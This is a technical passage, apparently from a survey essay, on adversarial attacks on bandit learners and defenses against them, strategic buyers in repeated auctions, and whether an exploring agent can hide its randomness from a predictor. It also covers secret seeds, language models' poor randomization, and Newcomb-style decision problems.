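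### Attackers who must commit first

All these attackers see the learner's choice before deciding what to falsify. Lykouris and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, who knows the learner's probabilities but must set the falsified rewards of all the options before the learner draws one. They measure the attack in each round by the largest change to any option's reward, even if the learner chooses a different option.

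Randomizing protects the learner here because the attacker wastes money falsifying rewards that the learner never sees. If the learner is deterministic, an attacker who can work out its next choice will spend money only on false rewards that the learner is sure to see.

Lykouris and colleagues begin with active arm elimination, which tries the remaining options in turn. For each option, it keeps a confidence interval, a range around the average observed reward that very probably contains the true average. It permanently drops an option once that option's whole interval lies below another's. An attacker can defeat this method by falsifying rewards in roughly the first log T rounds, because the learner never returns to a dropped option.

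The remedy is to run a fast copy of the method alongside a slow one. If the attacker's budget is 1,000, the learner uses the slow copy in about one round in a thousand, chosen at random. The slow copy is then exposed to only about 1 unit of falsification on average, and when it drops an option, the fast copy must drop it too. If the learner doesn't know the budget, it runs a series of copies, each used about half as often as the one before, and any option a slower copy drops is also dropped by the faster ones. With a budget of C, this multiplies the learner's usual regret by roughly K × C.

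*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improved on this with an algorithm called BARBAR, which only *adds* a term of order K × C to the usual regret. BARBAR divides the game into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and tries even apparently bad options a small number of times in every epoch. It sets its probabilities using only the previous epoch's data, which limits how long falsified early results can do harm.

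Both defenses depend on the attacker having to commit before it sees the learner's choice. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and BARBAR tries some option with probability 1%, or about 100 times. An attacker with a budget of 50 lowers that option's reward by 1 in 50 rounds. If the attacker has to commit first, the learner sees an average of 0.5 falsified rewards, which lowers the option's recorded average by 0.5/100 = 0.005. If the attacker can wait until the learner has chosen the option, the learner sees all 50, and the recorded average falls by 0.5.

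Each falsified reward does a hundred times as much damage in the second case, because the learner tries the option in only one round out of a hundred. The fast and slow copies have a similar weakness. Once the fast copy has dropped the best option, any later try of that option must come from the slow copy. An attacker who sees the choice therefore knows which rewards to falsify.

### How much it helps the attacker to see the choice

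Suppose a learner has ten options, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the rest give nothing, and an attacker can change the reported rewards by a total of 100. If the attacker sees each choice, it can report 0 the first 100 times the learner picks the good option, so the learner can't recognize that option until the 101st try. Even if the learner knows everything except which option is good, its best plan is to try one option 101 times, then the next, and so on. It goes through an average of 4.5 bad options first, and loses about 450 in reward.

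An attacker that has to commit first can't tell when the learner will draw the good option, so it must falsify that option in every round, and its budget runs out after 100 rounds. A learner that draws evenly among the options loses about 90 in that time and then needs only a few more tries, for a total loss of about 95. With a hundred options, the two losses would be about 5,000 and 150.

The learner's added loss therefore grows like K × C against the first attacker and like C against the second. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that no algorithm can do better than order K × C in the worst case if the attacker sees the choice. When the attacker has to commit, Gupta and colleagues can remove the factor K from their bound under some extra conditions, but BARBAR itself sometimes loses K × C.

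The difference is even larger if the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget. In one possible world, option A always gives a reward of 0.5 and option B always gives 0. In another, A still gives 0.5 and B gives 1, but an attacker reports 0 whenever the learner tries B. The learner sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it loses at most 1,000 over a million rounds in the first world, it tries B at most 2,000 times. In the second world, the attacker therefore needs a budget of only 2,000 to make the learner lose about 499,000.

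A typical learner guarantees a loss of at most about √T over T rounds, which is 1,000 in a million rounds. An attacker who sees the learner's choice before acting can therefore ruin such a learner with a budget near √T. An attacker who has to commit before the choice needs a budget near T to ruin BARBAR when there are few options, because a budget of C adds a loss at most proportional to K × C, where K is the number of options.

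### Wider confidence intervals

A learner that knows the attacker's budget can defend itself even if the attacker sees its choices. Lykouris and colleagues describe the simplest method on the way to their main result. It is active arm elimination with wider confidence intervals, which extend on either side of each average by

√(log(2KT/f)/n) + C/n,

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the option and f is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The first term covers ordinary bad luck. The second covers the worst that the attacker could have done, because lies that total C can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n. The reasoning doesn't depend on when the attacker chose its lies, so it also works against an attacker who sees the choice.

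In the two-world example, suppose the learner knows that the budget is at most 2,000 and tries A and B in turn. If we leave out the term for bad luck, the learner drops B in the first world once 0.5 is greater than 2 × 2,000/n, where n is the number of times it has tried each option. This happens after 8,000 tries of each, when it has lost 4,000. In the second world, the attacker uses up its budget after 2,000 tries of B, and B's average starts to rise. The learner drops A after 12,000 tries of each option, having lost 6,000 rather than 499,000.

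The learner loses 4,000 to this protection in the first world, even though that world has no attacker. A learner with ordinary intervals would need very few tries of B there. The method needs no randomness because it takes the options in rotation. It protects the learner by collecting enough data to outweigh every lie the attacker can tell, rather than by relying on the chance that a lie will miss.

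A learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget can give up on low regret and settle for a large share of the possible reward. Zuo presents two defenses of this kind, based on models of imperfect human choice similar to softmax. They require the learner to explore forever, but if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, they can bring the learner's share of the best possible reward as close to 100% as the designer likes. A constant exploration rate shows why this is plausible. The earlier learner with ε = 0.1 tries the better option in 5% of rounds, and an attacker whose budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds must eventually leave most of those rewards unaltered.

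### Results from 2025 and 2026

Di and Gu study a harder problem in which d numbers describe each option, the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and an adversary chooses new weights every round. A second adversary sees the learner's choice and falsifies the reward. Learners for such problems usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, to compensate for rounds in which they chose something else. Falsifying the reward by 1 for an option with a 1% probability then shifts the estimate by 100.

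Di and Gu's algorithm limits this effect by giving each option a "radius" that controls how far a single reward can move the estimates. With K options, attacks add a loss of order d × C to the usual regret of about √(dT log K). Without attacks, this matches the best known rate apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve the d × C term. For more general sets of actions, their method reduces the main term from the previous best of √(d³T) to d√T, which is a drop from about 32,000 to 10,000 when d = 10 and there are a million rounds. However, the general version isn't practical for large problems, because the number of options it has to consider grows exponentially with d. Both versions need to know the attacker's budget in advance.

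According to *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), most work on robust learners assumes an attacker who can't see the learner's action before attacking, while work on attacks usually assumes one who can. A learner with a published guarantee against "corruption" may therefore have no such guarantee against the attacks described above.

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) objects that earlier work assumed attackers could alter the reward in every round, often by more than real feedback allows. A star rating, for instance, can't go below the scale's minimum. The objection applies to Jun and colleagues, who put no limit on how much an attacker can subtract from a reward, but less to Ma and Zhou, whose falsified results stay within the normal range. The 2025 paper instead considers attackers who add fake data, such as feedback from fake users. These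 attackers can invent feedback about any option without waiting for the learner to explore it.

Training can also make a learner more resistant to attack. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests neural networks that learn each new bandit problem from the history of play. In one test against an attacker that adapted during the game, a network with ordinary training had an average regret of 60.2, compared with 44.6 for one trained against non-adaptive attackers and 21.5 for one trained against adaptive attackers. Without an attack, the ordinary network had a regret of 12.1 and the one trained against adaptive attackers 16.7, though that difference is within the margin of error. Unlike the wider intervals, this training has not been proven to work against a new kind of attacker.

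### Buyers who lie to a learning seller

A customer can falsify a learner's results without tampering with any data. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a website that sells advertising space to the same buyer thousands of times. In each round, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller doesn't know what the space is worth to the buyer, so it has to try different prices.

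Suppose a buyer values each ad at 0.8 but refuses every price above 0.1. A standard learning algorithm soon finds that higher prices earn nothing, and settles near 0.1. It has almost no regret, because 0.1 is the best fixed price against this buyer. Policy regret doesn't reveal the problem either, since the buyer follows the same rule whatever the seller does. Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

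Lying hurts buyers, unlike the earlier attackers, because they miss ads they wanted. Whether lying is worthwhile depends on how patient they are. Amin and colleagues multiply the buyer's profit in round t by γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is at most 1, and call the sum of these weights the buyer's horizon. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is about 10 rounds. They prove that the seller's strategic regret is at least proportional to this horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, the horizon is the length of the whole game and no seller can learn successfully.

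When the item is always worth the same to the buyer, a simple method works against an impatient buyer. The seller starts at the highest possible price and lowers it slightly after each refusal. For a sale repeated over a million rounds, Amin and colleagues' formula sets each cut at about 0.1%. A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a horizon of 10 then gains little by holding out, and the paper's bound guarantees the seller a price of at least 0.79 after about 230 rounds. With a horizon of 10,000, the bound guarantees only about 0.07.

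*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that strategic regret grows at least as fast as √T for every method in a broad family that includes this one. It also gives a different method, designed to deter false refusals, whose regret is within a factor of about log T of the theoretical minimum.

If the item's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues have the seller work in phases, each twice as long as the last. The seller starts each phase with test rounds, offering every price on a list a fixed number of times. In the remaining rounds, it charges the price that earned the most in the tests. The buyer's answers in those later rounds don't affect future prices, so it has no reason to lie then. But a lie during the tests can lower the price for the rest of the phase.

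Longer tests make lying less attractive. If the seller offers each price 128 times, one false refusal changes that price's acceptance rate by less than 1%. To change the result, a buyer must turn down many good offers first, and an impatient buyer cares little about savings that come much later. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes proofs that use this impatience to bound how many times such a buyer will lie, and it lists work by Golrezaei and colleagues among the methods for these buyers.

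The seller can also test bidders at random, one at a time. In an auction with several bidders, it occasionally picks one at random, ignores the others, and sells to that bidder at a randomly drawn price if the bid is at least that high. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 but bids 0.6 misses a profitable purchase whenever the price falls between the two, which costs an average of 0.2²/2 = 0.02 per test. Bidding 0.2 would cost 0.18. Smaller lies cost the bidder less, but they also mislead the seller less. Because the seller ignores the other bidders, a low bid can't affect what they win or pay in that round. If the seller collects the bids before revealing whether the round is a test, a bidder can't lie only in the tests, so underbidding also risks losing ordinary auctions.

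## Whether exploration can be hidden from a predictor

An auction seller can keep bidders from lying in its test rounds by not revealing which rounds are tests. An exploring agent could similarly try to hide from a predictor whether it explores at all, when it will explore, or which action it will take.

Suppose an agent deviates from its usual action with probability δ = 0.001. A predictor that has read the agent's code knows that it explores, and how often, but may not know when it will next deviate. The predictor can still be right 99.9% of the time by always expecting the usual action. An agent that rarely explores can therefore hide when it will explore, but its actions are still easy to predict.

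What the agent needs to hide depends on the predictor. Nozick's predictor, which leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes, only needs to know that the agent explores. The troll has to recognize which crossings are exploratory, and an opponent in rock-paper-scissors wants to know the agent's next throw.

### Counting deviations in simulations

If a predictor runs a copy of the agent n times, with fresh random draws each time, its chance of seeing at least one deviation is

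1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

With δ = 0.001, the predictor has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one deviation in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. In general, it needs about 3/δ runs for a 95% chance, so an agent that explores a tenth as often must be run ten times as many times. The predictor can never be sure that an agent doesn't explore. After 3,000 runs without a deviation, it can conclude only that δ is probably below 0.001.

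Suppose this predictor follows Nozick's rule as well as it can, and leaves the opaque box empty if the agent takes both boxes in any of the n runs. The box is then full with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which gives these average payoffs:

| Predictor | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | $990,010 | $999,001 | $999,900 |
| 100 runs | $366,042 | $904,793 | $990,049 |
| 3,000 runs | $10 | $49,713 | $740,807 |
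| Reads the exploration rate in the code | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |

With a single run, this is the proportional predictor. More runs increase the penalty, but for any fixed number of runs the payoff still rises smoothly to $1,000,000 as δ falls to zero. The payoff still jumps at δ = 0 only with the predictor in the last row.

Bell and colleagues expect penalties to be continuous in practice, partly because of sampling. The chance that a predictor sees any given number of deviations changes smoothly with δ. The average payoff therefore also changes smoothly, whatever rule the predictor applies to its results, even a sharp cutoff on the count.

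An agent whose exploration fades earns far more against a predictor that samples its behavior than against Nozick's predictor. The earlier agent, which deviates with probability 1/(2t) in round t, earned about $3,743 over 1,000 rounds against Nozick's predictor. Against a predictor that runs 100 simulations before each round, it would earn about $828 million out of a possible $1 billion.

An agent that hides in this way learns slowly. To keep the risk of detection at about 1% a round, it can deviate only once in 10,000 rounds if the predictor runs 100 simulations a round, or once in 300,000 if it runs 3,000. If the agent's policy stays the same, the predictor can also combine its results across rounds. At 100 simulations a round, it has 3,000 after thirty rounds, so a constant exploration rate doesn't stay hidden for long.

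A predictor that reads the source code can find the exploration step without waiting for a deviation, however small ε is. Lowering the exploration rate therefore doesn't protect the agent from this predictor, and the designer has to remove the exploration step or keep the code secret. A predictor that empties the box for every program that draws random numbers might be too strict, because a program can draw a random number that never affects its actions, for instance to break ties that never occur.

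If the predictor copies the agent's random seed, the starting value from which a program calculates its pseudorandom numbers, every run produces the same action. Counting actions across runs then won't reveal that the agent randomizes, but the predictor doesn't need to count, because it can learn what the agent will do from a single run.

### Schedules that only a stronger predictor can foresee

An agent can also use a calculation with no secret seed to decide when to explore. For example, it might explore in a given round if a certain very distant digit of π is a 7. Those digits are fixed, but they look random to anyone who can't calculate them in time.

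Garrabrant and colleagues make this idea precise for logical inductors. Roughly, they call a sequence of statements pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method, even one that uses the inductor's own past and present probabilities, can pick out a subset in which the statements are true more or less often than that. They prove that the inductor's probabilities for such statements approach p. If the relevant digits of π are hard to predict, an inductor will learn to assign a probability of 10% to exploration in every round. It will learn whether the agent explored in a particular round only after it has had time to calculate the digit.

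A schedule can take a long time to calculate and still be easy to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a program takes longer and longer to run but always outputs 0, 1 or 2. An inductor learns to expect one of these outputs well before it could finish running the program, even if no general proof exists. Similarly, if an agent's very slow calculation always led it to explore in every tenth round, an inductor would eventually learn the pattern. These results describe the long run and put no limit on how long the learning takes.

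Exploring in blocks, as Arora and colleagues recommend when facing opponents with short memories, also makes the timing of exploration easier to predict. The start of a block may be unexpected, but a predictor given the first move and the block length can predict the rest of the block.

Whether an exploration schedule without a secret stays hidden depends on how much computing power the predictor has compared with the agent. An agent built around a logical inductor first consults the inductor and then checks whether to explore, so it does slightly more computation than the inductor. A predictor with the agent's code and enough time to run it can repeat both steps and learn whether the agent will explore before the agent acts.

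*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 post by Garrabrant, considers both cases in a mixture of Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem. The agent keeps the bill it takes, and gets a much larger reward if a predictor expected it to take the five. In the first case, exploration is hidden because the predictor is the agent's own inductor, which can't predict whether the agent is about to explore. Its forecast is the same in exploratory and ordinary rounds, so the agent wrongly learns from exploring that taking the ten is better. In the second case, a far more powerful predictor foresees each exploratory move, so taking the five in an exploratory round earns the large reward and taking the ten forfeits it.

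### How many secret random bits an agent needs

With a secret seed, an agent can hide when it explores, even from a predictor that knows its program and has more computing power. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, worked out how long the seed has to be. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match, and loses a point if they don't. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so each should toss a fair coin in every round. Over n rounds, this takes n random bits, one per toss.

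If a player has only three random bits for a ten-round game, its program can follow at most eight plans, and an opponent that knows the program can list them all. In each round, the opponent prepares for the most common move among the remaining plans, then crosses out the plans that don't match what it saw. If the plans always split evenly, the opponent breaks even on average for three rounds while the list shrinks from eight to four, two and one. It then wins all seven remaining rounds.

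Budinich and Fortnow prove that this works in general. In each round, the points the opponent expects to win plus the bits of information it learns about the plan add up to at least one. If a player has fewer than (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds, the opponent can therefore win at least γ points a round on average. A player with just under 90 bits for 100 rounds would lose at least 10 points on average. The players need fewer bits if they care less about later rounds. If each round matters 1% less than the one before, 917 random bits are enough for an endless game in which neither player could gain more than 0.01 points in total by changing strategy. After the bits run out, both can follow a fixed pattern openly.

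The opponent's method quickly becomes impractical, because 90 random bits allow more than 10²⁷ plans. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players with limited computing power, whose running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. These players can come very close to a perfect standoff with far fewer random bits than rounds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because recovering the primes from their product seems to take a great deal of work.

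A program can use a one-way function to stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can tell from coin tosses. A seed of only 1,000 bits might be enough for a million rounds. An efficient opponent couldn't regularly beat a player who used this sequence, because its winnings would show that the sequence wasn't random.

Conversely, if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient program can predict the next move of any player with such a short seed more than half the time, which ends the standoff.

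*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends these results from matching pennies to two-player zero-sum games in general, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the game requires randomizing at all and computing power is unlimited, the number of random bits has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, even an efficient opponent can exploit a player who uses far fewer bits. The opponent watches the player's moves until it has learned enough about the secret bits to predict the next move, then plays the best reply. However, the proof guarantees the opponent an advantage in only one round, so its average gain per round could be very small.

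Hubáček and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography. Ordinary secret-key encryption also depends on their existence, so an agent that uses a good pseudorandom generator to hide its exploration takes the same risk as anyone who sends an encrypted message.

An agent that can run for longer than its predictor can use an even shorter seed. Under a further assumption about hard calculations, Budinich and Fortnow show that the number of bits can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 20 bits times a constant that depends on how long the predictor can run. Such a seed has so few possible values that a predictor with more time could try them all. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) reports an attack that exploited a small range of seeds to recover an image generator's secret seed in all 1,000 trials.

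An agent that rarely explores needs little randomness. At δ = 0.001, deciding whether to deviate takes about 0.011 random bits a round on average, or around 11,400 bits over a million rounds. Hiding every move in matching pennies for that long would take a million bits.

Some games require little secrecy. Hubáček and colleagues describe one in which both players get 3 points a round for cooperating. A player who stops cooperating gains at most 3 points in that round, and the other player then punishes it until the end of the game. The players can cooperate openly in every round but the last, when each tosses a coin. Each player needs only one random bit, however long the game lasts, because neither gains by predicting that the other will cooperate.

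An agent can also take its random numbers from physical noise, such as the quantum measurements that *Cheating Omega* recommends. The predictor then has no seed to copy, but the agent has to measure the noise after the predictor has made its forecast. If the agent measures the noise in advance and stores the results, a predictor with access to its memory can read them. Physical noise doesn't hide that the agent randomizes, since a predictor that reads the agent's code will find the instruction to measure the noise.

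### Holding a language model's weights and seed

Language models show how much a predictor gains by knowing the seed. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers set by training, determine a score for every possible next token. Many systems then add random noise, scaled by a temperature setting, to each score and choose the token with the highest total. The noise typically comes from a seeded pseudorandom generator.

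Suppose a model gives "left" a score of 2 and "right" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "left" 73% of the time. An observer who knows only the weights can calculate this figure but can't do better than guess "left". An observer who also knows the seed can calculate the noise added to each score. If the noise is 0.1 for "left" and 1.5 for "right", the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the observer knows that the model will pick "right".

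*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to check whether companies run the models they advertise. In its tests, a checker with the weights and the seed reproduced more than 98% of tokens exactly. For most of the rest, there were only two or three candidates. The mismatches arise because computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a score. The order can depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no random noise and produced 80 different answers.

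Rounding errors give an agent some protection from a predictor if the agent writes a long answer before acting. The checker has the actual text up to each token, while a predictor has to work out the whole answer in advance. A predictor that got each token right 98% of the time, independently, would reproduce 100 tokens without a mistake only about 13% of the time. It might still predict the action, since different wordings can lead to the same choice.

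Engineers are also removing these rounding errors for other reasons. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs with fixed seeds on two separate machines with the same type of chip all matched exactly. Different chip types produced scores that differed by about one part in ten million. *CoRun* (2026) describes a way to make a model's output independent of the other requests a server is handling. For three models, each of 32 prompts gave the same short output whether the server ran it alone or together with the others. An agent therefore shouldn't count on rounding errors to hide its choices from someone who has its seed and similar hardware.

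An observer who has only a model's weights may still have to estimate how likely a choice is by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it makes that choice, as with any other agent. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may settle the answer before the final step. The probabilities at that step then reveal little about how likely the choice was at the start.

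### When a language model picks at random

A designer might try to hide a language model's choices by telling it to choose at random. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They told Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit the pattern. Against a guard who chose evenly, any attack would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls per model, the models chose so unevenly that an attacker who picked the least-inspected server would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in about 70% of calls and server B in nearly all the others.

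An attacker can estimate how often a model picks each option by calling the same model with the same instructions and counting the answers. It doesn't need the weights or the seed. The models could explain that choosing evenly among the options was best, but they didn't do it. Using larger models or different temperature settings didn't solve the problem.

The later stages of training seem to make models worse at choosing randomly. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit without letting it reason first, it put 66% of its probability on one digit and 31% on another. The version from before those stages gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

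Other tests from 2026 found similar biases. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 tasks that each called for a random draw from some distribution, such as the number of failed parts in an inspection. It collected 100 answers per task and used a lenient statistical test to check whether they fit the distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while a much smaller Qwen model passed more than either. These models are no longer the newest, but size and general ability were evidently not enough to fix the problem.

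The biases can depend on details irrelevant to the choice. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to toss a fair coin, almost always answered "Tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish but leaned towards "Heads" in French. Most models did much better at making up random four-digit PINs. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a model's preferences among five moves changed with the order in which the prompt listed them.

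The sequences a model produces when it tries to be random can also reveal which model it is. *FLIPS* (2026) uses the biases in these sequences as a fingerprint. If an opponent identifies an agent's model this way and the weights are public, the opponent can download them and run its own simulations of the agent.

The models did much better when the randomness came from outside. Given a random number between 0 and 1, all but the smallest models that Gu and colleagues tested could choose evenly among several options by dividing the range into equal parts and checking which part the number fell in. Several models could also work through a simple pseudorandom generator step by step, with more than 90% accuracy, if the prompt supplied the code and a seed. But when they had to make up the seed themselves, they favored certain seeds, and their results were biased again.

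Letting a model write and run its own code didn't reliably help either. The models called a standard random number function, but the system that ran the code apparently started from the same seed each time, so separate calls kept producing the same number. The results improved when Gu and colleagues told the models to seed the function with the current time, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so and calls made at almost the same moment could still give similar results. A time-based seed is also easier for a predictor to guess, because an opponent that knows roughly when the agent acts has only a limited number of seeds to try.

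## What hidden exploration cannot teach, and exploring predictably

An agent that hides its exploration learns what an action earns when nobody expects it, but its designer usually needs to know what the action would earn if the agent took it regularly and the predictor knew. In Newcomb's problem, a player who unexpectedly takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, while one who is known to take both gets $1,000.

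### A reward for being predicted

The mixture of Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this failure with exact payoffs. If P is the probability that the predictor gave beforehand to the agent's taking the five, the agent's utility is

(value of the bill + 100 × P) / 1000.

The division only keeps the utility between 0 and 1, so it is easier to count in points. The agent gets 5 or 10 points for the bill it takes, plus up to 100 for being expected to take the five. An agent that is known to always take the five gets 105 points a round, while one that always takes the ten gets 10.

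In the first case, the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. If the agent's exploration threshold is 5%, it takes the less favored action in about 5% of rounds. The inductor can't predict which rounds those will be, so P is about 0.95 in every round if the agent usually takes the five and about 0.05 if it usually takes the ten. The table compares this with a predictor that foresees each exploratory move.

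| Predictor | Usual action | Five pays | Ten pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as the agent | five | 100 | 105 | 100.25 |
| As strong as the agent | ten | 10 | 15 | 14.75 |
| Foresees exploration | five | 105 | 10 | 100.25 |
| Foresees exploration | ten | 105 | 10 | 14.75 |

Suppose the agent starts out usually taking the five. It gets 100 points in most rounds, and 105 when exploration makes it take the ten. It concludes that the ten is 5 points better and switches. As the inductor learns the new habit, P falls to 0.05 and the agent's average drops from 100.25 to 14.75. Further exploration gives the agent no reason to switch back, because the five now pays 10 and the ten pays 15. The agent can look up P before it acts, but the ten pays 5 points more whatever P is.

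The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that usually cooperates gets 3 points, but it gets 5 when exploration makes it defect, because the opponent didn't predict the defection. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. This happens even to an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most glad to learn one had taken. Such an agent would normally cooperate with a good imitator, since its own cooperation is evidence that the imitator cooperates too. But it learns from its exploratory moves, which give no evidence that the imitator is making the same move.

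If the predictor foresees exploration, taking the five earns 105 points and taking the ten earns 10, even in exploratory rounds, so the agent should learn to take the five. The post says that the agent "would converge to almost always taking 10", but this must be a slip, because according to the same sentence, exploring into the five brings a reward and exploring into the ten brings a punishment. In the post's own version, the bonus also depends on a coin toss, which halves it on average as long as the agent hasn't seen the coin. Taking the five then earns 55 points on average, which is still more than the 10 for taking the ten.

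The agent's average depends on its usual action and is the same with either predictor. Switching predictors changes only which action gets credit for a high P.

The post's main use for the strong predictor is a harder problem, in which the agent sees the coin before choosing and the predictor doesn't. On heads, the agent gets the bill plus 100 times the probability that the predictor gave to its taking the five *on tails*. On tails, it gets only the bill. Against an accurate predictor, the four deterministic policies compare as follows:

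| On tails | On heads | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| ten | ten | 10 |
| five | five | 55 |
| five | ten | 57.5 |
| ten | five | 7.5 |

Trying single actions won't lead the agent to the best policy here, even when the predictor foresees every trial. Taking the ten earns 5 points more than taking the five on tails, and also on heads, because the bonus depends on what the agent would have done on tails. The agent therefore takes the ten every time and averages 10. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. Someone who refuses to answer certain questions even with nothing to hide suffers a small social penalty, but can then refuse without raising suspicion when they do have a secret.

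### What value-based learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues show that the trouble goes well beyond logical inductors. Their learners, like the ε-greedy one, act mainly on their estimates Q(s, a). The true value that an estimate should match is q_π(a | s), the expected reward from taking a in s and then following policy π, with later rewards discounted and with an environment that responds to π throughout. They distinguish two forms of ratifiability:

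- π is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest q_π of all the available actions.
- π is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes in a given state have the same q_π. Actions it never takes may be better.

Their main theorem concerns a learner that becomes greedy over time, meaning the chance that it takes an action with a clearly inferior estimate falls to zero. Its estimates must also become accurate, so that if its policy approaches some π, its estimates approach q_π. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable policy, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting.

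To prove this, suppose the learner's policy approaches π, and under π some action is worse than the best one by 1 point. Once every estimate is within a quarter of a point of the truth, that action's estimate is at least half a point below the highest. A learner that is becoming greedy takes such an action less and less, so π must give that action probability zero and take only the best actions.

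Several standard learning rules meet the accuracy condition in continuous problems if the learner tries every action infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Exploration that becomes rarer but never stops, such as density-zero exploration, tries every action infinitely often and also meets the greediness condition. A learner that stops exploring has accurate estimates only for the actions it keeps taking. The same argument still shows that those actions have equal values, so the final policy is weakly ratifiable.

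In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box pays 0 or 10 and the second box always adds 5. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, for a reward of 5. Always taking one box, for a reward of 10, is weakly ratifiable, as every deterministic policy is. A learner can settle on one box only if it stops exploring and never finds out that taking both would pay 15 in a round when the predictor expected one box. Not knowing this helps the learner here, though similar ignorance cost the agent $5 a round in the five-and-ten problem.

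A learner that can't settle on one box may still take one box nearly all the time. Suppose it estimates the value of each action by averaging all the rewards that action has paid, and after many rounds of one-boxing its estimate for that action is 10. It then explores by taking both boxes, gets 15, and switches to two-boxing. The predictor responds to the new policy, so the next round pays 5. The average for two-boxing is now (15 + 5)/2 = 10, and another round at 5 brings it below 10, so the learner returns to one-boxing. After that, about one ordinary two-boxing round that pays 5 offsets each exploratory round that pays 15. If the chance of deviating in round t is 1/t, the learner takes both boxes in only about thirty of the first million rounds.

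This outcome is consistent with the long-run frequency results of Bell and colleagues. They prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action converges, all actions whose share stays above zero must be equally good when the agent always takes them. Here one action is worth 10 and the other 5, so only one can keep a share above zero, but it could be either. A learner that starts by taking both boxes finds the opaque box empty when it tries taking only that one, so it keeps taking both. The inductor-based agent never benefits from averaging over rounds with different values of P, because it knows P in each round and compares the actions with P held fixed.

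Sometimes even a learner that stops exploring can't settle on the best policy. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions and takes the first with probability p. The first action gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − ½)², and the second always gives 1 less. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and averages about 0.50. It isn't even weakly ratifiable, because it mixes two actions with different values. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking the first action, which gives a reward of −24.

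Other problems prevent the learner from settling on a policy. An ε-greedy learner can't settle if the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, as in Death in Damascus, where a traveler must avoid the city in which a predictor expects him to be. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which a softmax learner drifts away from the only ratifiable policy whenever the learner gets close to it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each throw with the same probability as the learner, with a win worth 1 and a loss −10. The ε-greedy learners kept changing the throw they played most often, at longer and longer intervals.

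### Exploring in the open

If an agent learns the wrong lesson from unexpected trials, it could let the predictor anticipate them. Demski proposed this in the 2017 post *Predictable Exploration*. The agent would still explore now and then, but it would decide when by a rule that others can easily work out. Suppose it takes the five in every twentieth round, and the predictor knows this. P is then close to 1 in those rounds and close to 0 in the rest. Taking the five pays about 105 in those rounds and taking the ten pays about 10 in the others, which is the comparison the agent needs.

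The post points out two problems. One is that the agent's own inductor can also learn the schedule. In the nineteen rounds out of twenty when the agent is sure to take the ten, bets on what the five would pay are void, which brings back the five-and-ten problem. The scheduled rounds give the agent good evidence about the five, but nothing forces market prices in the other rounds to reflect it.

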